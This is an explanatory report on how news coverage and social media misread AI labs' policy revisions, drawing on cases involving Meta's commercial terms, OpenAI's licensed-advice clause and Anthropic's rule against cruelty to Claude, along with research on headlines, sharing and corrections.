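# How public misreading of AI lab policy changes affects the pressure on developers

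## How a change in a lab's policy reaches the public

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish rules for themselves and their customers. These rules cover, for example, how a lab tests a new model for danger, whether an employer may let a chatbot decide whom to hire, and whether the lab may train its next model on what people type. Labs revise these documents often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued five versions of its main safety document between February and July 2026. Most people learn of a revision from a headline or a social media post, which does not always match the document itself.

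### Three kinds of document

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for testing its most capable models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR counted twelve companies with such a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The company writes the framework and is the only party bound by it. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) as a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with power to appoint directors. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to list the changes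 in a dated changelog.

Some other labs have looser procedures. Microsoft publishes its updates "where appropriate", and xAI says only that it intends to publish them. California law and an EU code of practice now call on large developers to explain changes to their frameworks, but companies still decide whether to make those changes.

A usage policy contains the rules on what customers may use a company's models for. Here too, the company writes the rules, but its customers have to follow them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits an input, including people who use Claude through another firm's product and may never have seen the policy. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use and can warn, throttle or cut off a user. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the main penalty is also loss of access, and users can appeal.

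OpenAI may exempt specific partners from certain restrictions case by case, and Anthropic may sign contracts with some government customers that tailor the restrictions to their work, so a ban in the published text may not apply to every customer. Anthropic's automatic safeguards can also block an output even when the user has broken no rule, so the policy alone does not determine what a model will answer. OpenAI's policy contains no approval procedure for changes, only the heading "We update as we learn" and a form for people who want to hear about updates.

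Terms of service are the contract that users accept by using a company's product, and they include what the company may do with users' data. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, allow the company to improve its services using what people type and the output they receive. Users can opt out of OpenAI training its models on that material. The company promises 30 days' notice of changes that "materially adversely impact" users, and it initially decides which changes those are. Every other change takes effect as soon as OpenAI posts it, and a user who disagrees must stop using the service.

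The terms also make following the usage policy a contractual duty. OpenAI's users agree to comply with its policy, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporate Anthropic's policy. The law somewhat limits how quietly a company can change this contract. In February 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission warned that loosening data practices and telling consumers only through a retroactive amendment could be unfair or deceptive, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Says Unilateral Policy Changes for AI Product Development Could Be Unfair* (2024).

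### From the edit to the company's reply

In October 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops AI models, revised its commercial terms for business accounts. It publicly retreated from a new clause in those terms within a few weeks.

Under Meta commercial terms that were due to take effect on 30 October, account holders would authorise the company to run automated software over websites "associated with your products or services". Another sentence allowed Meta to use content from those sites to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products and services. Both sentences appear in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026). For a newspaper with a business account, the associated website would presumably be the one that carries its journalism.

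At this stage an outsider can easily mistake an edited page for a changed policy. On 25 June 2026 an automated tracker logged a revision of OpenAI's usage policies. The entry, ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), concerned one sentence, a list of interface languages that OpenAI had removed from the top of the page. Someone who saw only the alert could not have told whether the rules had changed.

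The company may then announce the change. Anthropic tells business customers that it will email them when it updates its commercial terms or usage policy, and Anthropic (2026) also keeps a page of past safety frameworks, some with a redline, a copy that marks every deletion and insertion. More often the announcement is a summary in the company's own words. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarizes a revision in four bullet points, two of which describe clarifications. One of these clarifications concerns "existing restrictions" on using OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them. The restrictions in the policy cover writing training tasks, scoring outputs and filtering data for such a model, even when somebody else does the training. A customer who reads only the summary cannot tell how many of these restrictions existed before the update.

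Next, somebody outside the company reads the document. For Meta's terms, this was Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, which consulted legal experts and reported on 15 October that the new language would allow Meta to scrape news sites. Sometimes the first reader is someone who posts a screenshot of a single paragraph on X. The screenshot leaves out the definitions and exceptions that govern the paragraph. It also leaves out the previous version, so people who see it can't tell whether the wording is new.

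The headline narrows the story further. On 22 October, EconoTimes covered OpenAI's four-part revision under the headline *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). The headline is accurate but covers only one of the four changes, a rule for services that pass customers straight through to OpenAI's models. The line beneath it explains that an app that uses an OpenAI model in its own features does not need approval on that ground alone. Someone who sees only the headline could conclude that every developer now needs permission, and many people who share a link have not opened it.

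Reposts can also drop the attribution. Bot Mutiny's article retells a report by The Verge, which came after Nieman Lab's. The article's full heading says that "Experts Said" the deleted language "Allowed Scraping of News Sites". The shorter title that the site supplies for link previews, "Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms", leaves out the experts and presents their interpretation as a plain description of the text.

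On 17 October, two days after Nieman Lab's report, Meta removed the sentence about using content from crawled sites and said that the crawling terms had applied only to its ads and business products. On 19 October, Bell (2026) reported in *Meta tweaks its new terms of service after backlash against scraping* that the changes had alarmed publishers and other holders of business accounts. The terms were on hold by 5 November, Cole (2026) reported in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause*. Meta's defence described what the terms were for and did not directly address what the lawyers had said the wording would permit.

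### Four kinds of misreading

The public account of a revision can be wrong in four main ways. The examples below use an imaginary lab called Larkspur.

| Kind of misreading | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A report of a policy change that did not take place | A popular post announces that Larkspur has started keeping deleted chats, but the clause in the screenshot is three years old. |
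| Overstated change | A report of a real change that makes it larger or more certain than it is in the document | Larkspur extends storage of chats flagged for abuse from 30 days to 90, and a reporter writes that it will keep every chat forever. |
| Misplaced attention | Coverage that fixes on a minor clause while weightier changes in the same document go unreported | Reporters joke about the new name of Larkspur's safety committee and overlook the deletion, two pages on, of its promise of outside testing. |
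| Missed change | A material change that drew little or no public notice | Larkspur halves the notice it gives before changing its terms, and no newspaper or prominent account mentions it. |

One revision can lead to reports in more than one of the table's categories, since different outlets pick up different clauses. Classifying a report requires comparing the old policy text with the new, because even a report that looks careful is not enough on its own.

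A disputed reading is not always plainly wrong, since the policy text may be ambiguous. A careful reader could take the sentence that Meta deleted in two ways. It covered "Meta Company Products, services, and features provided under these Commercial Terms" and any applicable supplemental terms. If "provided under" applies to the whole list, the sentence covers only the business products governed by those terms, which fits Meta's account. If it applies only to "features", the sentence covers Meta's products generally, possibly including its AI models.

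In other cases the company itself has encouraged the stronger reading. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called its framework "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it also included a procedure for the board to change the policy. Anthropic's own wording therefore gave readers grounds to see the policy as either a firm promise or a revisable plan. When a company later uses such a clause, people who feel misled may not have misread anything.

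### Accountability pressure

Accountability pressure is anything that makes a company answer for a decision and suffer some loss, and AI labs face it from several groups. Users can leave, which takes no legal knowledge. OpenAI's contract requires anyone who rejects new terms to leave, except when the change is to its arbitration rules. Journalists can publish what they find and keep asking questions. Investors can sell their shares, withhold new money or press management privately. Legislators can hold hearings and impose new duties by law, and regulators can investigate.

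Staff can protest, leak or resign, and some also have formal channels. Anthropic's framework provides for anonymous reports of suspected breaches, with quarterly updates to the board. It also rules out non-disparagement agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. How useful these provisions are depends partly on what employees can see. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the circulation of its fully unredacted Risk Reports, its assessments of the dangers of its own models, from all regular-clearance staff to a group of at least 200. The rest still receive minimally redacted copies. The reporting channel is also limited to breaches of the current policy. Once the board has amended a rule, conduct that would have broken the old version is no longer a breach, so staff must raise objections to the amendment itself another way.

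Consumers have limited access to the courts. OpenAI's contract sends most disputes to individual arbitration, with an exception for small claims, and users give up class actions and jury trials. As far as the law allows, it caps the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months. New users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. Users can also reject a later change to the arbitration rules within 30 days of its taking effect, in which case the last version they agreed to still applies.

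A mistaken report can create pressure through some of these channels but not others. A subscriber can cancel after reading only a headline, but a plaintiff has to show the clause itself to an arbitrator or a judge, and Meta's critics would have had to argue about the phrase "provided under these Commercial Terms". Pressure that begins with a misreading may therefore be strongest in its first days, before anyone has checked the document.

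The pressure may lead a company to withdraw a decision, which is a reversal, or to reword a text without changing what the company may do, which is a clarification. Meta's deletion of 17 October could be either. If the crawling terms had only ever covered ads and business products, as Meta maintained, the edit was a clarification, because the company gave up nothing by deleting the sentence. If the legal experts read the terms correctly, Meta gave up permission to train AI on publishers' work, and the edit was a reversal. The later pause is easier to classify as a reversal, because Meta did not go ahead with the terms, whatever the deleted sentence had meant, although the pause could end.

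The cases from 2023 to 2026 test whether public misreading of these documents increases or reduces the pressure on developers. A false alarm may push a company to write down a promise it had never made, but it may also give the company, and perhaps its staff, a reason to discount the next complaint. Judging a case requires knowing how the document read before and after the edit, what reporters and people on social media told the public, what the company did in response, and whether its conduct changed or only its wording. Conduct is usually the hardest to establish from outside, because a company may publish every version of its rules but very little about how it applies them.

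## What research shows about headlines and news coverage of AI

Few people read policy documents, and researchers have studied this as well as the headlines and news coverage people rely on instead. Much of this research concerns elections, crime figures and consumer brands, so applying it to AI labs requires some inference.

### Who reads the terms

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The biggest lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a made-up social network. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to Sovern, in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found that 74% chose a "quick join" option that let them skip the privacy policy. Everyone then saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National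 Security Agency, and demanded the user's first-born child as payment. Almost all participants (98%) missed these clauses. The few who declined the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed.

Older people did little better. In a later test by the same researchers, 83% of 500 people aged 50 and over accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or an eyeball, Public Citizen reported in *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*.

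In the first experiment, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also found that people who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read terms, both at sign-up and when a service changed them. For AI labs, which revise their documents often, this result matters more. But the students had little at stake in an invented network, and might have taken more care with a service that already held a year of their conversations.

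A safety framework never appears on a sign-up screen, so presumably even fewer users read it. It can still be useful, because a few expert readers can alert everyone else, as the lawyers Nieman Lab consulted did with Meta's terms. But the public then knows only what those readers and the press pass on.

### What AI news covers

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared AI coverage by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to summarise the moral of each article in one sentence and draw keywords from it. North American articles focused more on skepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, and less on progress and cooperation. The study's statistical model estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions.

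The negative tone of North American AI coverage seems to reflect the tone of the news in general more than hostility to AI. Piper and Pearman compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 that had turned up in the same search but were mainly about something else. Among the North American articles in this second group, the chance of a negative tone was 40.8%, higher than in North American articles about AI. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI coverage than elsewhere, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. Readers should probably attribute some of the negativity in a headline about a lab's new rules to the newspaper's usual tone.

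The models' labels are imperfect. Human raters judged the keywords at least moderately relevant for 96% of sampled articles with one model and 82% with the other. The articles also stop in September 2024, before the policy disputes of 2025 and 2026. In North American coverage, AI stories involving politics were the most negative. Stories about law and the media also leaned negative, while those about healthcare, finance and computer chips were more favourable. This is relevant to the later disputes because a change to a lab's rules on military use or copyright falls under the more negative topics.

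The tone of coverage also varies with who is quoted. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three prominent US dailies, found a generally cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses and present effects than to speculation about the future. Articles were more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. If the same holds for coverage of lab policies, a report that relies on a lab's announcement will tend to be more favorable than one that also quotes a critic, whatever the policy says. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* held society responsible for creating and solving AI's ethical problems more often than they held individuals responsible. Such broad coverage does little to help readers understand what a particular company promised in a specific clause.

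Older studies describe news coverage of AI that largely followed the industry's lead. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets in 2018. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of the articles focused on new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. The institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that a third of the distinct sources in the coverage came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and that other researchers found a similar pattern in Canada. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Chuan, Tsai and Cho, which found that AI stories in three leading US newspapers appeared mostly in the business and technology sections and dealt mainly with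 productivity and profit.

These older findings are compatible with the wary tone of recent coverage, because a company can prompt a story without controlling how the reporter tells it. It is harder to say whether companies still prompt stories as often as they did in 2018, since the newer studies mostly measure tone. Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* reports that media critics and researchers think announcements, platform algorithms and newsroom speed still shape AI coverage heavily, but that is a judgement, not a count. If they are right, reporters are more likely to miss policy changes that labs don't announce. An announcement gives reporters a date, a summary and someone to quote, while a quiet edit to a page gives them none of these and is covered only if somebody notices it.

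Coverage is also uneven across companies. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) counted 12,000 articles published during 2025 by 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%. Carma sells media monitoring, and Anthropic's share may have changed since. But the gap suggests that a trivial policy change at OpenAI could get more coverage than a serious one at a smaller lab.

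The business press matters too. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) studied coverage of AI risks, and about a quarter of the US articles in its sample came from *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider*, whose readers include investors.

There is little evidence on how reporters treat safety promises. Carma found that presenting itself as the safety-first company had not brought Anthropic substantially more positive coverage than other major AI firms received. Reporters may have doubted the promises, or they may have written about other things. None of these content analyses checked news reports against the policies they described, so they give no estimate of how often reporters misreport a policy revision.

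### How a headline affects people who read the article

An accurate headline can mislead by putting a minor point first. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) tested whether reading the article corrects the false impression.

Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes an experiment in which 51 Australian undergraduates read invented news stories. In one story, burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much further over the long term. Half the students saw a headline about the long-term fall, and the other half saw one about the short-term rise. Both headlines were true. On a quiz afterwards, students with the matching headline scored 58% on average, and those with the misleading one scored 46%.

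The students who had seen the misleading headline still drew sound conclusions from the factual articles. The mismatch between headline and article was obvious enough for readers to notice and allow for it, according to a passage from *The New Yorker* that StatsChat quotes in *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014). Misleading headlines had the opposite effect on readers of opinion pieces, whose memory held up but whose reasoning suffered. Ecker and colleagues suggest that the headline steers how people interpret the rest of the article, and that people struggle to update a first impression even when the text contradicts it.

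The burglary story resembles much reporting on AI policies. Judging by Ecker and colleagues' results, someone who read the whole EconoTimes article about OpenAI's revision would remember the three changes missing from its headline less well than if the headline had been broader. Commentary on a policy change may do more harm than a plain report, because the headlines on opinion pieces impaired readers' inferences, and people usually read such a story to work out whether they can still do something or whether their data is safe.

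In a second experiment, 47 students read about a crime, such as a financial scam, next to a photograph of someone involved. When the headline was about the culprit but the photograph showed a victim or prosecutor, the students rated the person pictured more negatively.

These studies used small samples of students at one university, who read invented stories, and not every study of headlines has found an effect. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning* (Munger, Luca and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, one of them run through Facebook ads aimed at people with a strong taste for clickbait. They found no effect on any of the three outcomes. However, their headlines used emotional partisan appeals, while Ecker's gave the wrong emphasis, so both results can be right. An emotional headline about an AI lab's policy change may therefore do less harm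 than a calm one that emphasizes the wrong clause.

Headlines about AI also cause confusion because they often make the product the subject of the sentence, as did the 2025 rumour that ChatGPT would stop giving medical advice. A headline about what a chatbot "will no longer do" blurs the distinction between rules for customers and the model's behaviour. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a study that includes 1,631 articles about language models, challenges the assumption that describing the software in human terms always feeds hype. However, the study examined framing, not how such wording affects readers' understanding of a company's rules.

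### Sharing without clicking

People who don't open an article see only its headline. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. Around 75% of the time, people shared a link without clicking on it first.

The data came from Meta and covered links that US users had shared more than 100 times, according to Penn State, where Sundar works. Because Meta had added random noise to the figures to protect privacy, the team concentrated on links with more than 2,395 shares, where the noise mattered less, Snyder explains in NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*. The 75% figure therefore describes widely shared links and may not hold for rarely shared ones. Snyder also points out that some people may have read a story elsewhere, such as on a newspaper's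 own site, before sharing a friend's post about it. They would count as not having clicked.

The closer a link's political slant was to a user's own views, the more often the user shared it without opening it, and partisans did this more than neutral users. Sundar and colleagues conclude that headlines and the short blurbs beneath them drive the spread of political content. The data predate the public argument over AI labs, but the pattern may well carry over, because a person who already believes that a lab is abandoning its principles has little reason to open an article that appears to confirm it.

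In *Social Clicks*, Gabielkov, Ramachandran and colleagues (2016) tracked links shared on Twitter to the BBC, CNN, Fox News, *The New York Times* and *The Huffington Post* for a month in the summer of 2015. They matched 2.8 million shares with 9.6 million clicks, using counts from the link-shortening service bit.ly, and estimated that 59% of the links received no clicks from Twitter.

News outlets and others turned this into the claim that most people share articles without reading them. In the blog post *Read me first?*, the statistician Lumley (2018) quotes a Newseum Institute tweet making this claim and suspects that most news sources that repeated it had not read the paper. The 59% is a proportion of links. Most of the unclicked links were to obscure articles that hardly anyone had shared, and together they made up only 15% of all shares. The data also did not show whether the person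 who posted a link had read the article. The claim is what this report calls an overstated finding, and people spread it while warning others to read before sharing.

Gabielkov and colleagues also found that almost all sharing took place in the first hours after a link appeared, while clicks continued for days. Readers who open an article on the second or third day may notice that the headline was wrong, but by then most of the sharing is over. This fits the idea that pressure from a misreading is strongest early on. However, both studies count links and so leave out screenshots of single paragraphs, which may be a large omission for AI policies.

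### What a correction repairs

Psychologists call the lingering effect of a corrected claim the continued influence effect. In the standard test, participants read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire and then learn that this was wrong. When asked later what could have caused the explosions, many still mention the chemicals, even though they remember the details of the story. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* explains that a correction usually reduces people's reliance on the false claim, but that they often still rely on it more than if they had never heard it.

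Whether a correction seems to work depends on the comparison being made. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small effect after correction (a correlation of –0.05). Chan and Albarracín pooled 75 studies of scientific misinformation and concluded that debunking was on average unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, argued that this result came from averaging two kinds of effect that should have been kept separate. Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied that they had combined several research approaches to judge debunking as a whole. The critique seems persuasive, since an average across different comparisons is hard to interpret, and the small effect Walter and Tukachinsky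 found is a better guide to how much influence misinformation keeps after a clear correction.

That estimate comes from people who received the correction, mostly in experiments. Conditions after a policy scare are less favourable. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people have heard it several times, and when the correction arrives late. All three conditions are met when a newspaper misreads a lab's terms, other outlets repeat the error over a weekend, and the company replies on Monday.

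The effect of a correction fades, even when the correction is prompt. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports an experiment with about 600 people that measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in their reliance on false claims was due to correction. The figure was 0.49 when people were questioned immediately and 0.07 after a delay. The influence of the false claims also faded, from 0.43 to 0.15, so a false alarm that nobody repeats may lose much of its force even without a correction.

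A correction can also persuade most of the people who see it but miss most of those who saw the original claim. King and Escobari (2025) drew on more than 84 million tweets in *Can Correction Messages Reduce the Spread of Fake News on Social Media?* and describe efforts by government agencies and fact-checkers to limit the spread of false claims as largely ineffective.

Research on false claims about companies is the closest match to an AI lab's situation. *Countering Corporate Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies with 5,650 participants, found that when organisations responded, belief in the false claim fell by 0.24 standard deviations, a small to medium effect, and attitudes towards the organisation improved by 0.19. Warning people before they met a false claim looked especially promising. For a lab, that would mean publishing a marked-up copy of the changes and a plain explanation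 along with the new text, before anyone posts a screenshot.

After a false claim about a company spreads, its reputation is harder to repair than people's beliefs. *Familiarity backfire effects?* (Nibat, Trendel and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 4,337 participants that tested a common worry among managers, that denying a false claim makes it more familiar and so more believable. In a pilot survey of 301 managers, 69% had heard of this danger. The studies found no support for it. Repetition did increase belief, but fact-checking labels reduced it by at least as much, both immediately and after a delay. The same corrections only partly restored people's opinion of the brand, and they helped well-known brands less than unknown ones, so they may do less for the reputations of companies as well known as OpenAI and Meta.

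In experiments by researchers at emlyon business school, false news damaged a company's reputation, and warning participants that the news was false did not reduce the damage. Part of the reason was that people assume others are more gullible than they are, so they expect a false story to lower the company's standing with others even if they don't believe it themselves. An investor who knows that a report about a lab's policy is wrong could therefore still sell, expecting customers to believe it. This kind of pressure would continue even after people understood the policy correctly, at least among those who care what others think of the company.

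None of these experiments tested what people thought an AI lab's policy allowed, so the results may carry over only in part. Nibat and colleagues used false claims and compared the labels "False" and "Disputed". The "False" label more than cancelled the effect of repetition, while "Disputed" had a smaller effect. A fact-checker could use "False" for a false alarm about a clause that has not changed in three years. But "Disputed" was the strongest label a fact-checker could honestly have used for the report that Meta's terms would let it train AI on news sites, because the wording allowed two readings.

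## Two usage-policy updates: medical advice from ChatGPT and cruelty to Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their usage policies about a year apart, and in each case a single line drew most of the public attention. Many people wrongly took OpenAI's line to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. Anthropic did add a new rule against cruelty to its Claude models, but in the same document it dropped a ban on targeting individual voters, and far fewer people heard about that change.

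### The advice clause

OpenAI's policy of 29 October 2025 centers on a list of prohibited uses. Between real-money gambling and unsolicited safety testing, the list includes "provision of tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This rule restricts customers and contains no instruction to the model, so ChatGPT could go on answering as before.

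OpenAI already had a similar rule. Its previous policy allowed tailored legal, medical or financial advice only if a qualified professional reviewed it and people were told that AI had helped to produce it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* notes that older versions didn't mention a licence. The new sentence replaced "qualified" with "licensed", stopped naming financial advice and dropped the duty to disclose. None of these changes banned medical answers. Dropping the disclosure duty probably mattered most to the public, since a client might well want to know that a chatbot had written a lawyer's letter.

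None of this appears in OpenAI's changelog. The entry for 29 October is one sentence about reflecting "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services". In March 2025 OpenAI had kept separate lists of universal rules and rules for people building products with its models, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade site. Merging such lists can extend a rule for developers to all users, even if the wording stays the same. The changelog doesn't show whether that happened. The January 2024 entry likewise described an update as making the policies clearer, although OpenAI had removed an explicit ban on military use.

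### How the rumour spread

The claim that ChatGPT would stop giving advice spread widely through Nexta, a Belarusian news outlet based in Poland, and Kalshi, a US prediction market that posts news flashes on X. According to PPC Land's timeline, Nexta published its report early on 3 November 2025, and several outlets repeated it that afternoon without checking the policy. David McSweeney, a search consultant who looked up archived versions of the policy, called the story "literally one report that just kept getting parroted".

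The rumour's origin may be less clear than that. Fact Crescendo's *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice* dates it to late October and describes posts on Facebook and Instagram, many citing screenshots of supposedly blocked questions. The Decoder found the claim on LinkedIn.

Some lawyers also believed that the update banned ChatGPT outright from giving legal advice. They celebrated it, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), and had a commercial reason to, since ChatGPT competes with them. McSweeney also noticed that Grok, the chatbot on X, at first confirmed the reports and changed its answer only once it had the details.

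On 3 November Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, wrote on X that the claim was "not true". Singhal added that this was "not a new change to our terms" and that ChatGPT would continue to help people understand legal and health information. That evening at least one person, the search specialist Pedro Dias, deleted a post that had spread the story. If PPC Land's timeline is right, the correction came quickly, on the same day as the press reports.

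The evidence about ChatGPT's behaviour supports Singhal. Two weeks later, Bloomberg Government reported that ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked. PPC Land reports that some Reddit users described refusals while others described normal answers. These accounts are weak evidence of a change, because a chatbot's answers vary between conversations anyway.

The rumour was therefore a false alarm, but several of the corrections contained errors. PPC Land called the March 2025 wording identical to the new text, which conflicts with The Decoder's remark about the licence. The Decoder relied on the changelog as evidence that nothing relevant had changed, but the changelog's one sentence about merging several lists can't establish that. Fact Crescendo quoted OpenAI as writing that ChatGPT "must not be used to provide medical, legal, or financial advice", a sentence that is not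 in the 29 October policy. It also told readers that ChatGPT cannot interpret symptoms or recommend medicines, which nearly repeats the rumour. Singhal was right that OpenAI had not introduced a new ban, but the wording of the rule had changed.

### Liability for bad advice

A better reason to worry about the clause appeared in Bloomberg Government on 17 November, where some of the lawyers quoted saw the wording as a way to move liability from OpenAI to its users. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, described an attempt to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel called it "just a shift in liability" and said nobody yet knew whether it would work as a legal defence.

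They argue that because the usage policy is part of the contract, someone who relies on ChatGPT for tailored legal advice without involving a lawyer may be in breach before anything goes wrong. If the advice is bad and the user sues, OpenAI can point to the breach, and Roberts thinks it could also countersue. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer at FisherBroyles, added that a malpractice claim requires some kind of agreement to give legal advice. Telling users to involve a professional makes such an agreement harder to show.

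OpenAI's clause covers advice "that requires a license", so the user has to work out which advice that is. US states generally forbid people without a licence to practise law, but they define the practice of law differently and often vaguely. In 2014, South Carolina's supreme court decided that LegalZoom was not practising law when it helped customers fill in legal forms. A chatbot that drafts a contract and explains the risks is harder to classify.

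It is unclear whether the clause applies to people asking about their own problems. McSweeney read it as a rule against using ChatGPT's answers to advise somebody else. The word "provision" supports this reading, since a person who asks about a rash is receiving advice rather than providing it. But Roberts expected the clause to hurt people who represent themselves in court, which assumes a broader reading. OpenAI did not respond when Bloomberg Government asked about the intent behind the wording.

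Singhal's denial left this question open, because the rumour had been about something else. People wanted to know whether ChatGPT would still discuss their health, and once they knew it would, there was little left to report. PPC Land told marketing teams that they could carry on as before. The rumour gave OpenAI an easy claim to deny, and the denial made the clause seem settled. The lawyers still raised liability two weeks later. The rumour may even have helped the lawyers, since Bloomberg Government mentions the mistaken celebrations near the start of its article and might not otherwise have looked at the clause.

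OpenAI faced a few days of pressure over what ChatGPT would answer, but very little over who bears the loss when an answer is wrong. It denied the rumour and did not change the policy. A copy of the policy from 7 November, four days after Singhal's post, has the same sentence and no new changelog entry.

### The cruelty clause

Anthropic announced its new usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. Anthropic now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule appears in a section on cruel and psychologically harmful conduct, after eight items on subjects such as harassment, self-harm and violent content.

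The first two adjectives narrow the rule considerably. They exclude a single outburst, which is not sustained, and insults from a researcher testing the model, which have a purpose. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's announcement narrows the rule further, limiting it to "extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose" and exempting ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. The policy itself does not list these exemptions.

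The primary means of enforcement in Anthropic's announcement is for Claude to end the conversation, according to *The Claude 'Ban'* (2026), an audit of the coverage by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website. Anthropic had already given two Claude models this ability in August 2025 as part of its "exploratory work on potential model welfare", research into whether a model's interests might matter morally. Goa reports that Claude was to use it only as a last resort, after repeated refusals and attempts to redirect the user, and never when someone seemed at risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic has not published figures on how often Claude ends a chat.

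Users keep their accounts when Claude ends a conversation, but the policy's general sentence on enforcement makes no exception for the cruelty clause. Anthropic has left it unclear whether someone could lose an account over cruelty alone.

### Headlines and backlash

The news spread partly through a screenshot that Jane Manchun Wong posted on X, according to *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026). Some outlets worded their headlines carefully. *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026) quoted the clause's own adjectives, and CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* included the "extreme cases" limit in its summary.

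*AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, The Daily Beast, 2026) overstates the change in its headline. "Bully" covers much more than sustained and needless cruelty, "bans users" suggests that people lose their accounts, and the present tense implies that the rule was already in force, though it was still five weeks away.

The Stochastic Parrot compared 13 headlines with the policy text and rated five as supported, eight as stretched and none as unsupported. These ratings need some caution because an AI model, Claude Opus 5, produced them, and the rule is about how that model is treated. But they fit the examples above, where the exaggeration is in a word or two.

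Sood's statement that the policy did not explicitly mention banning users could also reassure readers too much, because the policy's general sentence on enforcement allows Anthropic to terminate access.

Most of the backlash was about what the rule implied. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) described a fierce debate and warnings that the rule encourages people to treat machines as though they have human feelings. TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* also reported a "huge debate" about this. Others made fun of the rule, as The A.V. Club did in *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*.

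According to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (CubicleZombie, 2026), a summary on the forum Slashdot, Anthropic accepts that there is no evidence that Claude can suffer but argues that uncertainty about AI consciousness justifies precaution. Goa notes that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, and Pope Leo XIV have publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. Goa also cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model's estimate of the probability that it is conscious was 15–20%. Such an estimate is poor evidence either way, because it may only reflect what the model learned from human writing.

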